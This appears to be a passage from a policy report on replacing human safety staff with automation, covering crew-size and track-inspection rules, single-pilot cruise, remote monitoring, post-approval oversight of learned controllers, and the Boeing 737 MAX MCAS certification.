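Public comments on Part 57 closed on 15 June 2026, and a presidential order set 23 November as the deadline for the final rule. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a narrower rule, on reusing government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal a month before its deadline, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. For now, an applicant who wants an unstaffed site can use Part 53 or ask for an exemption from the older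 rules.

### The second person in the locomotive

In April 2024 the FRA adopted a rule that requires at least two crew members on most American trains. The rule exempts helper locomotives, which push heavy trains uphill, and locomotives running without cars. Small railroads can use one-person crews under certain conditions, and some established one-person operations can continue. The largest railroads must petition the FRA for approval and include a risk assessment.

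The railroads' trade group, the AAR, wants the rule repealed. It describes the rule as a campaign promise by Joe Biden and says the FRA never quantified a safety benefit that would justify the cost. Railroads also point to positive train control, a system that automatically brakes a train before it passes a stop signal or takes a curve too fast. The system now covers most of the main lines where passengers or the most dangerous cargo travel, and it does part of the job that conductors used to do when they called out signals.

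The unions reply that conductors do much more than that. If trackside equipment detects an overheated axle, the conductor walks back to inspect it, which can take 45 minutes on a train 3 kilometres long. A lone engineer would have to leave the locomotive or wait for someone to arrive by road. After a collision at a level crossing, the conductor can help the injured or uncouple the train so that ambulances can get through. When an oil train derailed and burned at Casselton, North Dakota, in 2013, crew members helped to move undamaged tank cars away from the fire.

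Lac-Mégantic is the accident that comes up most often. In July 2013 a lone engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town and did not set enough handbrakes. The train rolled away during the night, derailed and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A colleague might have noticed that too few handbrakes were set, but might also have gone along with the engineer.

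With so little data, much depends on who has the burden of proof. The AAR expects the regulator to show that a second person makes trains safer, while the unions expect the railroads to show that one person is as safe as two. When the FRA first proposed a crew-size rule in 2016, it acknowledged having no conclusive statistics either way. The evidence changed little over the next eight years, but the agency withdrew the proposal in 2019 under a new administration, lost in court over the withdrawal in 2021, and adopted the present rule under the next administration.

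The industry challenged the 2024 rule in court, but by August 2026 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals had upheld it, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*. The majority held that the agency had reasonably justified its safety rationale, but the ruling does not establish that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews.

The rule appears to have still been in force in early December 2026, but it may not last. The FRA's deputy administrator said in September 2025 that the agency had to remove ten regulations for each new one, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025), and it had 57 deregulatory efforts under way in June 2025. Repeal would not immediately remove the second crew member, because many union contracts also require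 a conductor.

Some railroads have proposed having conductors drive trucks along the line and look after several trains. Both sides could narrow their dispute if the railroads measured how long these conductors take to reach a problem on a stopped train, compared with a conductor already aboard. The truck may well be faster in a yard with a road beside the track, but it may take hours in a mountain pass.

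### Driverless metros and ore trains

Some railways run with nobody in the cab, but their lines have features that replace much of the driver's work. People who favour smaller train crews often point to these railways.

| Crew's task | Driverless metro | Rio Tinto's ore railway | US main-line freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying signals and speed limits | Automatic train control | Automatic train control | The engineer, backed by positive train control on many lines |
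| Watching for people and obstacles | Tunnels, fences and often platform doors | A remote line, with equipment at level crossings | The crew |
| Inspecting a stopped train | Staff from a nearby station | A team sent by road | The conductor, on foot |
| Helping people after an accident | Station staff and the control centre | Few people live nearby | The crew, until help arrives |

Paris converted its oldest metro line to driverless trains between 2011 and 2012. The operator installed platform doors at all 25 stations before the last drivers left the cabs. The doors probably improve safety even with a driver, so a fair assessment of driverless trains would compare their safety with that of a staffed line that also has platform doors.

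The mining company Rio Tinto runs the largest driverless freight railway, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. It made its first driverless ore delivery in July 2018, after the national rail safety regulator approved the system. The programme cost about $940 million. Staff in Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away, supervise trains about 2.4 kilometres long. The company benefits partly because trains no longer stop to change drivers, who used to travel long distances by car to reach them.

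Rio Tinto owns the mines, track and port served by its Pilbara line, and its cargo, iron ore, is neither flammable nor toxic. Few American freight railroads operate under similar conditions. Their trains run through towns and over thousands of public crossings, and some carry chlorine or petrol. The Pilbara line is good evidence that the control equipment can drive a heavy train over long distances, but poor evidence about what happens when a train hits a vehicle such as a school bus.

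In May 2024, one of the driverless trains on the remote line ran into stationary wagons and derailed. Nobody was hurt, but a driver in the leading locomotive might have been. Removing people from a train also keeps them out of danger, and that benefit should be weighed against the risks of running without them.

### How airlines lost the flight engineer

Until the 1980s most large airliners had a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems from a separate panel. US rules once required a flight engineer on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds, and Douglas designed its first DC-9 to weigh slightly less. In the mid-1960s the FAA dropped the weight limit and started to judge each design by the crew's workload, much as the NRC is now moving from using a staffing table to assessing each design.

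Larger two-pilot aircraft then led to a long dispute. The pilots' union wanted three-person cockpit crews on new airliners and threatened to strike. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force led by former FAA administrator John McLucas, and the union agreed to accept its findings.

Jets with two-person and three-person cockpit crews had been flying similar routes for more than a decade, which gave the task force evidence that today's reviewers mostly lack. Some airlines flew the Boeing 737 with two people, while others flew it with three under union contracts. In July 1981 the task force reported that it had found no sign in the accident record that a third person made flights safer. It concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new DC-9-80, as well as the Boeing 757 and 767, which had not yet entered service. Boeing was already building 767s with a place for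 a flight engineer, and converted most of them for two pilots before delivery.

The removal of the flight engineer is a strong precedent for cutting a post after machines have taken over its work, but a weaker one for removing one of the last two pilots. Automatic systems had taken over balancing the fuel and switching generators, and a central display told the pilots when something failed. Much of the second pilot's job is to check the first, which those systems don't do. No airline has flown large passenger jets with one pilot for a decade, so a new task force would have no such record to compare.

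### One pilot in cruise

The current proposal would keep two pilots on board. On very long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots, who take turns to rest. Under what EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Two pilots could do a trip that now takes three. At the median US pilot's pay and 700 flying hours a year, leaving one pilot off a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers would save about $13 a passenger, not counting benefits.

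EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study leaving one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. The researchers identified the risks, reviewed earlier research and ran simulator tests. They also considered flights with only one pilot on board. In 2025 they reported that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate a level of safety equivalent to having two pilots at the controls. The main problems were that the lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, that nobody would catch that pilot's errors, and that the sleeping pilot would be groggy when woken. The lone pilot also could not use the toilet without leaving the cockpit empty or waking the other pilot.

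The study did not establish that the arrangement is more dangerous by some known amount. It found that the case for equivalence was missing, and under this test the applicant has to supply it. A calculation shows how much evidence that might take. Aviation doctors have long used a rule of thumb that a pilot's chance of sudden incapacitation should be at most 1 per cent a year, or about one in a million per hour. With two pilots, it is most dangerous near the ground, during about a tenth of the flight, and the other pilot might fail to take over one time in 100:

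1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

That matches the usual target for catastrophic failures. If the lone pilot collapses in cruise with the autopilot on, the sleeping pilot has to wake and take over. To meet the same target during single-pilot cruise, the sleeping pilot could fail to do so in time only once in 1,000 cases. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3,000 trials with pilots who were really asleep, without a single failure.

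In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. For about ten minutes no pilot was flying the aircraft, which had 199 passengers aboard, but the autopilot held it steady. The captain's normal door code didn't work, and the co-pilot eventually recovered enough to open the door. The incident shows the danger of leaving one pilot alone, but also supports the manufacturers' best argument, that automation can keep the aircraft flying. A lone pilot can also do deliberate harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

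Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault had both worked on the concept. Supporters argue that a new cockpit could detect an unresponsive pilot, wake the other one and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime, and that longer sleep would leave both pilots fresher for landing. Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association, say the motive is cost and that the second pilot is an essential safeguard. Each side has money or jobs at stake. The manufacturers are right that the finding concerns present cockpits, and EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" aids. Airlines could first use these aids with two pilots and record how often they detect something a pilot missed, which would supply some of the missing data.

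### Whether distant staff can step in

Companies that remove on-site staff usually promise that someone elsewhere will intervene if necessary. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and a remote operator may wait months for one. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

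Alarms spare operators from constantly watching gauges, but they depend on the right sensor working, and they don't explain what is wrong. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, one control-room operator was responsible for three units while one of them was starting up. A faulty instrument showed the liquid level in a tower falling when it was rising, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

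Someone who arrives late also has to work out what has already happened. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected while the captain was on a rest break. He returned to the cockpit about 90 seconds later. Two colleagues were there to explain, but he still did not understand the situation when the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. A remote operator would start with less information than the captain had.

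Skills also fade without practice, some faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. This is a concern for remote staff, because their remaining work would be mostly diagnosis.

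In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect these problems to be more pronounced in advanced reactors. They describe long quiet periods followed by sudden spikes in workload. They also warn that operators may misjudge what state the automation is in, known as mode confusion, or send commands to the wrong reactor.

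A remote pilot's mistake while intervening has already caused an accident. In 2006 a console froze while a US border patrol drone was flying over Arizona, and the pilot switched to a second console. A lever on it was set to cut off fuel, so the engine stopped and the drone crashed.

Watching several units adds a problem that averages hide. With the microreactor cost model's 24 four-hour interventions a year, each reactor needs attention 1.1 per cent of the time. If one monitor has 20 reactors, the chance that at least one of the other 19 already needs attention when a call comes in is

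1 − (1 − 0.011)^19 ≈ 19 per cent

That is about 90 overlapping calls a year. With five reactors per monitor, the chance of an overlap is about 4 per cent, or five overlaps a year. Both figures assume that problems at different reactors occur independently. A storm that disturbs the grid could set off alarms at all 20 reactors within a minute, and the monitor would be most useful then.

How much this matters depends on the time available. If a reactor can cool itself for three days without help, the person monitoring it has time to finish the first call, get advice and send someone to the site. A train driver may have only ten seconds to act, which is too short for a remote operator to make up for a late alarm. Morrow and Hughes Green similarly distinguish plants where the operator has only a basic shutdown command from those where people may have to step in during conditions nobody anticipated.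 The shutdown job is much easier to train for and test.

Before a company removes its on-site staff, a reviewer can ask it to test whether remote staff can take over their safety role. The company runs unannounced drills, including at night and on quiet shifts, and counts how often the remote staff recognise the problem and respond in time. If the safety case assumes that the remote operator fails one time in 100, the company would need 300 drills without a failure to support that figure under the 3/n rule. A company that finds this too expensive can keep someone on site or design the plant so that the safety case does not depend on the remote operator.

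## Replacing human inspection with automated inspection

Inspectors report faults but don't control anything, so a company can run a machine alongside them for years and compare what each finds. American railroads could do this with track inspection long before anyone proposed fewer inspectors. In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) first let a railroad replace some visual inspections with lasers. It later refused to let three railroads go further and lost twice in court. In December 2025 it opened the practice to every railroad in the country.

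### What the lasers measure

A track geometry measurement system uses lasers and motion sensors under a rail vehicle to measure the distance between the rails (the gauge), the difference in their height, and how straight and level they run. Older systems need a dedicated crew, while newer ones are mounted on ordinary trains. These measurements need little machine learning, but camera systems that detect damaged parts often rely on it. *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a Federal Railroad Administration report to Congress, describes these camera systems as not yet proven to be as accurate or reliable as visual inspection.

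The lasers measure track geometry better than people do. They measure gauge to within 0.04 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), while an inspector on foot with good hand tools probably gets within an eighth of an inch. They also measure the track under load. Worn ties can hold the rails at the right distance until a train pushes them apart, so someone measuring empty track may find nothing wrong. The agency's standards require the system to measure within 3 feet of a wheel carrying at least 10,000 pounds.

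Inspectors usually drive along the track in a road vehicle fitted with rail wheels, and sometimes walk. They look for blocked drains, vegetation, rotten ties, worn switches and cracked joint bars (the steel plates that bolt two rails together). Lasers that measure track geometry cannot detect any of these directly. A rotten tie may eventually let the rails spread apart, which the lasers can measure, but a blocked drain doesn't affect the measurements until the ground under the track starts to move.

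Federal rules require two visual inspections a week, at least a day apart, on the faster main lines. Slower track needs only one a week if it carries little freight and no passenger trains.

### Tests, refusals and lawsuits

BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, started its test in 2018 on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. It ran the lasers more often and cut visual inspections in phases. It had to meet a stricter safety benchmark before each new phase. The track workers' union sued to stop the test and lost in 2019.

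BNSF reported that the automated system found 4.54 defects per 100 miles, against 0.01 for visual inspection. According to Judge Smith's 2023 opinion in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, the FRA put the ratio at 200 to one. Five other railroads ran their own tests, but several, including CSX, never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum.

In January 2021 the FRA let BNSF continue and add its 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. That June BNSF asked to add another 4,717 miles, mostly between Chicago and Seattle. The agency refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was still studying the subject. It also turned down Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific, according to *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025).

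While BNSF's request was pending, an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board later wrote that automated inspection should supplement inspectors, not replace them, and the Rail Passengers Association and other opponents of the waivers often quote that passage. But BNSF had no waiver for that line, so the accident is not evidence that fewer visual inspections cause derailments.

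BNSF challenged the refusal, and in 2023 a federal appeals court found that the FRA had barely explained it. The agency refused again and gave longer reasons. The committee then closed without agreement, and in June 2024 the court ordered the FRA to expand the waiver. In that decision, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) held that a waiver must be consistent with railroad safety but need not improve it. Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unjustified, but objected that ordering the waiver did not give due regard to the agency's safety expertise.

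The court also accepted the FRA's view that the comparison should be between automated inspection with all the visual inspections and automated inspection with fewer of them. Railroads may run the lasers as often as they like without a waiver, so the extra defects the lasers find are a good reason to use them, but don't show that a railroad can safely do fewer visual inspections.

### From a proposed rule to a waiver

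In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed making laser inspections compulsory without reducing visual inspections. The proposed rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), would have required at least three laser inspections a year on most main lines, and action within an hour of the system passing over a defect. The affected railroads already ran the lasers that often, so nearly all of the estimated cost of about $13.7 million a year came from the one-hour limit, which would require 94 more maintenance workers. Accidents caused by track geometry had been doing about $19 million a year in reported damage, so the rule would have had to prevent about 70 per cent of that damage to pay for itself, leaving aside deaths and injuries.

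Under a new administration, the railroads asked for the opposite. In its *TGMS Waiver Petition* (2025), filed in April, the Association of American Railroads promised earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations. In a decision letter of 5 December, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request for five years.

| | Railroads' request | Waiver |
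|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections, now twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Laser inspections | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if severe | 24 hours, or at once if severe |
| If defects exceed the limits | Full visual inspections return after two months | Full visual inspections return the next week |

The time limits start when a qualified employee has reviewed the data, not when the train passes over the defect. The letter requires a prompt review but sets no deadline for it.

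A reviewer can estimate what the cut means for a defect that only a person can find. If inspections are T days apart and each has a chance p of finding the defect, then

average time until someone finds it = T × (1/p − ½)

If inspectors notice a certain kind of crack half the time, it stays in the track on average for about 5 days with two inspections a week, 10.5 days with one, and 23 days with two a month. On a line with 30 trains a day, about 160, 315 and 685 trains would pass over it, respectively. These figures assume that each inspection is equally likely to find the crack, even if earlier ones missed it, so the actual delay is longer for cracks that are hard to see from a vehicle.

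To keep using the waiver, a railroad must have no more than 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 severe ones. A defect is severe if trains would have to slow by two or more speed classes to comply with the rules. In the first 11 months of 2024, the FRA's own inspection cars recorded 8,452 geometry exceptions over 188,146 miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), or about 4.5 per 100 miles. If the two counts are comparable, only track well above average qualifies. The letter also forbids railroads from imposing a temporary speed limit just before a laser run and lifting it afterwards without making repairs.

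However, both limits concern geometry, so a railroad could stay within them even if its joint bars were cracking more often. BNSF's 2021 waiver also included a measure of the defects found by visual inspection, but the new one has no such limit. Instead, railroads must send the FRA a monthly list of every defect, with its type, its location and whether a person or a machine found it. They must also report every derailment on the affected track within 24 hours, however small the damage.

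The FRA can change or cancel the waiver if a railroad breaks a condition or new safety information emerges. It can also pause the waiver even if the railroad has met every condition, for instance after a derailment caused by the track, or if the defects FRA inspectors find differ significantly from those the railroad found.

### Comparing detection by defect type

The unions and the railroads both use numbers that favour their side. SMART-TD (2025), which represents train crews, quotes the president of the track workers' union as saying that inspectors look for 27 types of defect and automated inspection detects only about 27 per cent of them, or roughly seven. That percentage depends on how the union groups the defects, for instance whether it counts all geometry faults as one type. Counting types also gives a rare, minor fault the same weight as a common cause of derailments.

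BNSF's figures of 4.54 and 0.01 defects per 100 miles inspected have a different problem. Inspectors who cover the same track twice a week find few new defects each time, which makes their rate look poor. On 100 miles of track, 104 visual inspections a year cover 10,400 miles and, at BNSF's rate, would find about one defect. Monthly laser runs cover 1,200 miles and would find about 54. The lasers would still find about 52 times as many defects over the year, compared with 454 times as many per mile inspected.

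A reviewer therefore needs the number of defects of each type found per 100 miles of track per year. The numbers below are illustrative, and the lasers run monthly in both columns.

| Type of defect | Two visual inspections a week | One visual inspection a week |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 50 | 54 |
| Ties and fastenings | 6 | 6 |
| Joint bars | 4 | 1 |
| Switches | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 66 |

The total has gone up slightly, but inspectors now find only a quarter as many cracked joint bars. This may be because they spend more of their time checking the lasers' findings, which the waiver requires someone to do on site. Or the railroad may have replaced its old joints, leaving fewer cracks to find.

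Norfolk Southern (2025) responds to safety concerns by pointing out that visual inspections found fewer defects as its test progressed. That could mean the track improved, but fewer inspections may also find fewer defects even if the track is no better.

An independent check can show whether inspectors are missing cracked joint bars or the joints have improved. If inspectors are missing three cracked bars per 100 miles each year, then after a year a separate crew that walks 100 miles of randomly chosen track should find about three unrecorded ones. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, the crew would have only a one-in-20 chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the joints have improved.

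The derailment record is less helpful. The FRA told Congress in November 2021 that no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test territories. The lasers measure geometry best, so derailments from other track defects would be better evidence of any harm from cutting visual inspections.

The FRA has argued that most of the defects the union says only people can spot also change the track geometry, and that the remaining inspections would find the others before they became dangerous. The first claim is plausible for rotten ties. But a joint bar can crack without moving the rails much, so for some defects the geometry may change too late to give warning. Determining how often that happens would require data broken down by defect type.

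### A bill to require complete detection

In May 2026 Dina Titus, a Democratic congresswoman from Nevada, proposed a much stricter test. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would bar the government from waiving a railroad safety rule if the alternative inspection method misses any defect that FRA rules recognise as unsafe. It would also require two visual inspections a week on most faster main lines, ending the cut that the 2025 waiver allowed there. The amendment also calls for regular laser inspections. It is only a proposal, so it doesn't bind the FRA.

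The FRA concluded in 2023 that no combination of available technologies can detect every defect its rules cover. The amendment would therefore rule out replacing inspectors with machines alone, even if the machines prevented more derailments. Visual inspection would fail the same test, since inspectors miss small changes in geometry and can't see cracks inside a rail. A narrower rule could forbid a waiver only if some dangerous type of defect would stay in the track longer than it does now. A railroad could meet that rule, and it would still protect against the loss of joint-bar inspections in the example.

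The definition of a defect can change too. In April 2026 the FRA removed one limit on track surface from its rules because it considered the limit redundant. The effect on defect counts is probably small, but anyone comparing the years before and after should apply the same definition to both.

### Collecting data before the cut

When the union challenged BNSF's test, the FRA argued that it could not test the new combination while the old inspections continued alongside it. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation* (2019), but the argument is only partly right. To learn which defects each method misses, a railroad has to run both on the same track, which it can do before cutting any inspections. It has to cut inspections first only to measure the effect of inspecting less often.

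The test programmes produced good evidence that lasers find geometry defects, but much less about the effects of reducing visual inspections, because several railroads never reduced them. The best evidence on reduced inspections comes from BNSF's waiver and from commuter railroads. The Long Island Rail Road has operated since the 1970s under a waiver that allows weekly visual inspections plus a geometry car run every quarter. Its record is long, but its trains and operations differ a lot from those of a freight railroad.

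Most of the remaining data under the 2025 waiver will come from after the cut. This is defensible because the cut is moderate and the FRA can reverse it quickly. But railroads have to submit only one month of inspection records from before the start. At the example's rate of four cracked joint bars per 100 miles a year, a railroad with 500 miles under the waiver would find fewer than two in that month, far too few to show whether detection later fell by half. Railroads must already keep inspection records, so submitting a full year of them would have added little work.

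Railroads also choose which lines to include, and will probably start with their best track. The FRA could get a fairer comparison by keeping some similar lines, chosen at random, on the old schedule. No railroad could start before early January 2026, so none has yet completed a year under the waiver. After the first year, the agency plans to consider allowing even fewer visual inspections.

Until then, railroads have a practical reason to keep their inspectors. A railroad that exceeds either defect limit must return to two visual inspections a week, starting the following Sunday, and it can't do that if it has already let the inspectors go.

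## Monitoring after approval and withdrawing authority

A regulator approves a learned controller on evidence about one plant, one version of the model and one group of staff, and all three change afterwards. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect worsening performance, drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service. In a good answer, the applicant names the measurements, the people who will read them and the results that would end the controller's authority.

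### What changes, and how it shows

| What changes | At the water tank | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The plant ages | The inlet valve closes more slowly | The level responds later than the simulator predicts |
| Inputs leave the operating domain | A new customer pushes production above 100 per cent | Logged hours outside the declared range |
| The company retrains the model | The new version opens the valve faster | The two versions give different outputs for the same readings |
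| Staff stop checking | Operators approve moves within a second or two | Shorter review times and fewer rejections |

Ageing equipment can undermine the safety case even if the learned controller still performs well. The tank's runtime monitor disconnects the controller at 2.33 metres, a threshold set for a valve that closes in 20 seconds. If wear slows the valve to 30 seconds, the monitor needs a margin of 22 centimetres instead of 17, so the water can reach the float switch at 2.5 metres. The level record may look normal until the monitor has to act, but timing the valve in a monthly test would reveal the problem.

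Drifting inputs are also easy to miss, because each reading can stay within its limits while the combination is new. For example, production at 90 per cent is within the tank's declared range, and low supply pressure may be too, but the two may never have occurred together in the training data. A company can check for this by calculating how far each set of readings is from the nearest training examples.

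### Reading the measures

Demands on the protection system are the most direct measure, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose the safety case claims that the controller will trigger the float switch at most once a year on average. If the true average is one, three or more demands will still occur by chance in about 8 per cent of years, and four or more in about 2 per cent. A reviewer might therefore investigate at three and withdraw authority at four. But a controller that averages three demands a year would stay below four in about 65 per cent of years.

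Near misses give an earlier warning because there are more of them. Suppose the company counts a near miss whenever the level passes 2.4 metres, and this happens ten times a year with the approved controller. With a controller three times as bad, it would happen 30 times. If the trigger is six near misses in three months, the approved controller would reach it in about 4 per cent of quarters and the worse one in about 76 per cent. The company has to define a near miss in advance and count them automatically, because a fall in staff reports may only mean that people have stopped reporting.

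Time outside the operating domain should be close to zero. Under the tank's safety case, staff must switch to the PID loop when production leaves the declared range, so every hour in which they don't is a breach, even if nothing goes wrong. Such hours are also weak evidence for a wider domain, though companies may be tempted to use them that way. One per cent of a year is 88 hours, and by the 3/n rule, 88 hours without a failure only show that the controller fails less than about once in 29 hours.

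Operator overrides are the hardest to interpret. Suppose operators reject 40 of every 1,000 recommendations in the first year and only 8 in the third. Either of two very different changes could explain the fall:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | First year | Third year, better controller | Third year, less attentive operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Share that operators reject | 80% | 80% | 16% |
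| Overrides | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Bad recommendations carried out | 10 | 2 | 42 |

A falling override rate can mean that the controller has improved or that operators have stopped paying attention. Engineers can find out which by examining a random sample of the recommendations that operators accepted. In a sample of 200, they should find about eight bad ones if operators have stopped paying attention, but probably none or one if the controller has improved. A rising override rate is also ambiguous, because operators may have come to distrust a controller that works well.

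### Why regulators favour frozen models

Failure-free hours count only towards the version of the controller that ran them. If a company retrains its controller every January, no version gets more than a year of service, so at a single plant the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below 3 failures a year. Freezing the model also prevents it from learning errors from a faulty sensor, and lets investigators rerun the exact version after an accident.

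Plants change over time, so a company that never retrains its controller may end up running one trained for a valve, a raw material or a pattern of demand that no longer exists.

A change should need new approval if it affects anything the safety case relies on, which includes much more than the model's coefficients. Extending the tank's range to 110 per cent, adding a sensor input, letting the valve move faster, altering the monitor or removing an operator would all need new approval. Replacing a level gauge with an identical, calibrated one needs only a record. A plan agreed in advance is most useful for changes in between, such as retraining the same network on new data from the declared range.

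Medical devices offer a working model. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives guidance on the plans that manufacturers submit for future changes to a device's AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The law firm Ballard Spahr writes in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the agency has authorised a plan, the manufacturer needs no new marketing application for each change the plan covers.

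A plan for the water tank might work like this:

1. The company may retrain the network once a year, with the same ten inputs and the same limits on the valve.
2. The new version must pass the original 10,000 simulated upsets and a fresh set that its developers have not seen.
3. It then gives advice for a month while the old version controls the valve.
4. Engineers compare it with the version the reviewer first approved, and explain every case in which the valve positions differ by more than 5 points.
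5. The old version stays installed, so that an operator can restore it within a minute.

If a new version fails any step, the company has to drop it or apply for approval. The test needs fresh upsets because developers who face the same test every year will gradually tune the model to pass it. The comparison must be with the first approved version because five updates that each move the valve by 4 points could shift it by 20 without any of them exceeding the 5-point limit. Restoring the old version quickly matters more here than for many medical devices, where a doctor looks at the output before anyone acts on it.

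Whether a full review is worth its cost depends on how likely an update is to be bad. Suppose one update in 20 raises the accident rate from one every 2,000 years to one every 67, and an accident costs $100 million. Installing updates without review then adds an expected loss of about $72,000 a year. A full review costing $600,000 would take more than eight years to pay for itself, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then. If the tests in the plan cost $50,000 and catch 90% of bad updates, they pay for themselves in about nine months. If an accident costs $1 billion, the full review would also pay for itself within a year.

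### How MCAS gained authority

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen without this kind of change control, although the software involved did not use machine learning. The MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, updates an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

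The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which judges Boeing and the FAA harshly, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

Those records show how training costs influenced what Boeing disclosed. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the price cuts could have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and they decided to describe it outside the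 company as an addition to an existing system.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing gave the FAA this result, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. That August the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about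 two hours.

Boeing did not repeat its failure analyses after the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed. A fourfold increase in how far a system may move a control surface should require a new review.

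### Delegated certification

The FAA lets qualified employees of a manufacturer check compliance on its behalf. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself but delegated the final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to an inspector general's review reported by Insurance Journal (2020).

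Delegating to manufacturers makes sense because their engineers know the product best and no regulator could afford to employ enough specialists to repeat all their work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

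The FAA also depended on Boeing for the information it needed to decide which tasks it could safely delegate. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the ten-second test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". A regulator can delegate tests and calculations more safely if its own staff decide how critical a system is and review that decision whenever the system's authority changes.

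### Two crashes before the grounding

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The captain later logged several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches used to cut its power. The next day the same aircraft took off with a new crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A complete report of the near miss would have given the second crew vital information.

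An alert that compares the two sensors could also have helped, but it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

In November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, without naming MCAS. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

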